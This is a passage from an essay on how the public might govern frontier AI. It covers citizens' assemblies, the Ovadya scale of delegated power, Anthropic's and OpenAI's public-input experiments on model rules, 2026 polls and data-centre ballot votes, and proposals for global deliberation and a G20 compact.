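In *Democracy and Its Critics*, Dahl proposed that some ordinary citizens learn enough to judge questions like these on behalf of the rest. A "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand people, chosen at random, would study one issue for about a year and then announce their choice. They could meet remotely, hold hearings, commission research and take advice from specialists. Dahl meant this to supplement the legislature, not replace it, and thought the verdict would show what the whole public would want if it knew as much. A separate minipopulus could choose the issues, so that officials couldn't keep the awkward ones off the agenda.

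The citizens' assemblies that governments have held are mostly smaller and shorter. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* describes the Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens that helped end a long political deadlock over abortion. Its members spent five weekends on the subject, and 64 per cent voted to allow abortion for any reason. A parliamentary committee then studied their recommendations, and in May 2018 about 66 per cent of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. The assembly gave politicians the confidence to put a question they had been avoiding to the whole electorate, which made the decision.

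An assembly of 99 people can reliably reflect informed public opinion unless opinion is closely divided. If 55 per cent of well-informed citizens would favour a pause in AI development, a random group of 99 has about a 16 per cent chance of voting against it. For a group of 1,000, the chance is less than one in a thousand. Real assemblies do somewhat worse because many of the people invited decline to come. Letting one small assembly settle a close question about catastrophic risk would be unwise.

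Governments can also ignore an assembly. President Macron promised in 2019 that the proposals of a French climate assembly of 150 citizens would go forward "without filter". He rejected three of its 149 proposals almost at once, and his government weakened or dropped many others.

Several American groups now hold such discussions about AI, including the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI, both listed in Tech Policy Press's *Toward Representative AI Governance*. These discussions can inform state and local policy, but a panel in Utah can't bind a developer in California.

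### From advice to binding decisions

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) set out a scale for how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process. They modelled it on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, and it works for companies, regulators and governments.

| Level | What the democratic process does | What the organisation gives up |
|---|---|---|
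| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Gives advice, when asked, on a question the organisation chose | Nothing, since it can interpret the advice as it likes |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect by default | The freedom to ignore the result; it can amend or veto only by a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision, if it is feasible and within the agreed question | The veto |
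| 4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically when a set condition is met | The choice of when to ask |
| 5 | Decides when and how such processes are used | Control over the process itself |

An organisation can be on different levels for different decisions, so a company can look very democratic by giving up control of small things. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews what the company removes from its social networks, reaches level 4 on individual posts but only level 1 on general policy. The board is also not meant to be representative of the public.

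Ovadya and colleagues warn against binding an organisation to the verdict of people who were badly informed, unrepresentative or open to manipulation. Before an organisation gives the public more power over a decision, the process has to be good enough, the organisation has to be legally and technically able to bind itself, and the public has to know about the process and accept it. They see the strongest case for giving up power where a decision harms other people, those people can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense of a public process. A decision to risk a catastrophe meets these three conditions.

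The best-known trial of public rule-making for AI did not go beyond level 1. Anthropic trains its model Claude partly with a written "constitution". During training, another model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a given principle. Anthropic's employees had written the principles, so in 2023 the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to see what the public would write.

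In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. Each had to vote on at least 30 statements before writing one. Together they wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The organisers admitted only people who had read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because participants without that background had been confused and gone off topic in earlier trials. Dahl would have taught such people about the subject instead of excluding them. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they judged irrelevant or impossible, leaving 275 statements. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, on the grounds that the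 model couldn't do that.

Software sorted the participants into two groups with different opinions and estimated how likely a member of each group was to agree with each statement. Multiplying the two probabilities gave the statement's score. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8) and just missed the cut-off of 0.723. If 98 per cent of one group agreed but only half of the other, it scored 0.49. The organisers set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

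This scoring protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also leaves the hard choices unresolved. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither got enough support from both groups, so neither entered the constitution. In Christiano's scheme, choosing between such values is the citizens' main job. A similar vote on very powerful AI might show firm support for honesty and fairness but fail to settle how much danger to accept.

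Anthropic's own paper, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports that the two constitutions overlapped by about half. The public's put more weight on balanced information and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. Both did equally well at language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public's rules showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. Public input did not measurably harm the product, which answers a common worry about involving the public.

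Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used only one clause of the public's constitution, on disability rights, to train a model it released. They say the experiment could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set its criteria for accepting the results in advance, and level 3 if it had promised to adopt the results. For a later constitution, the company got help from outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*.

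OpenAI went a little further in *Collective alignment* (2025). It surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and found that they mostly agreed with its existing rules. It changed some of the rules they disagreed with, but it still chose both the questions and the changes.

*Power to the People?* (2022) argues that exercises run by private companies "cannot stand in for democratic politics". *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) finds a similar problem in public agencies, which have become very good at recording what communities say without letting it limit what the agencies do. Neither company asked people whether it should build more powerful models. Companies are unlikely ever to put that question to a binding vote, so the public needs another way to ask it.

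### Whether building needs permission

In *AGI and Democracy*, a 2024 essay for Harvard's Ash Center, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal call for "a democratic greenlight, not just guardrails", meaning that the public should have to approve AGI before anyone builds it. Most debate about AI concerns safeguards and takes for granted that somebody will build AGI. Lazar and Pascal argue that AGI is not inevitable and that a few people at a few companies are choosing it for everyone. Companies that invite public input still control the agenda, and once investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, financial interests will determine it.

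Lazar and Pascal point to human cloning as a technology that societies chose not to pursue. AI is a much harder case, since few businesses or armies ever wanted clones. They also worry, as Rost does, that people would hand a well-behaved AGI one governing task after another and eventually let it set their priorities. If the public permitted an AGI to be built, it would therefore also have to decide what the AGI may never govern.

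Requiring permission would work like Kornbluh's automatic defaults. If developers needed an act of Congress to train a model above some limit, political deadlock would stop them instead of leaving them free to proceed. That suits a technology whose worst effects are irreversible. But 41 of 100 senators can block most bills, so senators representing a minority of Americans could deny everyone else new medicines.

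Voters have more experience deciding who benefits. In 1976 Alaskans amended their state constitution to put part of the state's oil income into a permanent fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. A country could treat AI profits or computing power similarly. But in 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half the dividend, and the courts let the cut stand because the constitution protected the fund but left the payments to politicians. With AI, voters would do well to settle the rules for both the fund and the payments early, while AI's owners still need their consent.

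Austin argues that any system for governing AI should at a minimum be representative, transparent and accountable, which is a weaker requirement than prior permission. The White House Accord does badly by this standard because Congress never voted on it and it has no penalties. An ordinary regulator with a mandate from Congress and public hearings could meet all three conditions without a citizens' assembly.

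In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the political philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that AI governance doesn't need broad direct participation to be legitimate, and that such participation duplicates what institutions already do. He also argues that participation takes resources, which leads to new injustices, that it creates moral blind spots, and that it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that make people call for it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. The 1972 reactor hearings, in which citizens' groups cross-examined the government's witnesses, are a good example of what that could mean.

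His point about cost is serious. If Dahl's thousand citizens each received $50,000 for their year, their pay alone would be $50 million, five times what Kornbluh says the federal AI testing centre gets annually. That money might do more good spent on engineers. But *The urban right to AI* argues that cities already pay to consult people about physical infrastructure, and that the effort should grow with the risk. By that standard, an expensive process is justified for deciding whether to build very powerful AI, but not for setting the tone of a chatbot's answers.

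Public participation is redundant only if the elected institutions are working. Ireland's elected parliament avoided the abortion question for years. Congress has avoided AI in a similar way, and a citizens' assembly might help it start legislating, though Congress would still have to pass the law.

### What American voters said and did in 2026

Polls suggest that most Americans want more caution than they are getting. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64 per cent of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Austin cites polls in which 57 per cent wanted immediate federal regulation, 63 per cent wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards "even if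 it slows down AI development".

The last figure is the most informative, because the question mentioned a drawback. People might answer differently if a pollster told them that a pause would let China catch up or would delay a cancer drug. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that polls give only broad indications of how the public might judge particular proposals. Polls show which direction voters favor, but a regulator couldn't derive a limit on risk from them.

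AP-NORC also found that 21 per cent of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the November elections. In Christiano's account, voters depend on reliable sources to learn whether the state is doing what they asked. Some voters will get their information about AI regulation from AI products made by the companies that Congress would regulate.

On 3 November, people in ten states voted directly on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) reports that the industry lost almost all of them. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

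A binding local vote gives citizens more power than any assembly or survey on AI has given them so far, but over something much narrower. A town can refuse a data center or insist that it use less water, but it can't decide what the computers inside will do, inspect a model, or limit how capable the next one will be. A developer that loses in one town can try others until one agrees. If enough towns refuse, construction becomes slower and more expensive, and some of it may move to countries where residents have no vote.

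Most of these voters were also deciding about local effects, not the risk of human extinction. Someone who votes against a data centre because of the noise hasn't expressed a view on that risk, and someone who votes for it because of the tax revenue hasn't accepted the risk on behalf of the next state. A town bears nearly all of the noise but hardly any of the danger, so only a national government, or several together, can ask the people who face the danger whether they accept it.

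### People without a vote

Even a perfect American referendum would leave out about 96 per cent of humanity. Van Buuren raised the same problem about nuclear war. The comparison with interest rates, which also affect foreigners, is weak when everyone could die, because no foreign government could protect its citizens or compensate them afterwards.

It isn't obvious what people in other countries would choose. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous. If Americans voted to go ahead, they would impose a danger on people who hadn't agreed to it, and if they voted to stop, they might withhold cures and wealth from people who badly wanted them. Children and people not yet born have no vote.

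*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Audrey Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents the whole world and is independent of both developers and governments. It compares the AI race to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters who trust each other share a stag and the rest settle for hares. The two states in *The Manhattan Trap* are in a similar position. Such hunters need assurance more than force, which for Landemore and Tang means a way to verify what everyone is doing and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators invited by American companies and using those companies' own definitions of danger won't reassure Beijing.

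A global assembly could be a more credible witness than people invited by a company, but it would still need someone to do the verifying. Its members from authoritarian countries might not feel free to speak, and the US and Chinese governments could both ignore it. It would be most useful if it could shape a treaty that governments were already negotiating. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring public deliberation into international AI governance, is trying something similar. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum.

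Britain wants governments to act first. Andy Burnham's government will use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026).

The G20 includes the United States, China, India, the European Union and the African Union, so a compact could cover nearly all frontier development and represent most of the world's people. Some of those people, though, can't vote out the governments that would represent them. The proposal so far includes little detail about who would check whether members kept their promises, and governments could disclose information to each other without the public learning anything new.

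Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, December 2026). A parliamentary committee had asked for such a bill in September. A British law couldn't stop a developer in California from training a model, which is a good reason to want an agreement. But a British law could set conditions for selling that model in Britain, and British voters could hold their own MPs responsible for those conditions. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI may take over AI research before the G20's leaders have agreed on anything. Parliament could pass a law now and amend it when the compact is ready.
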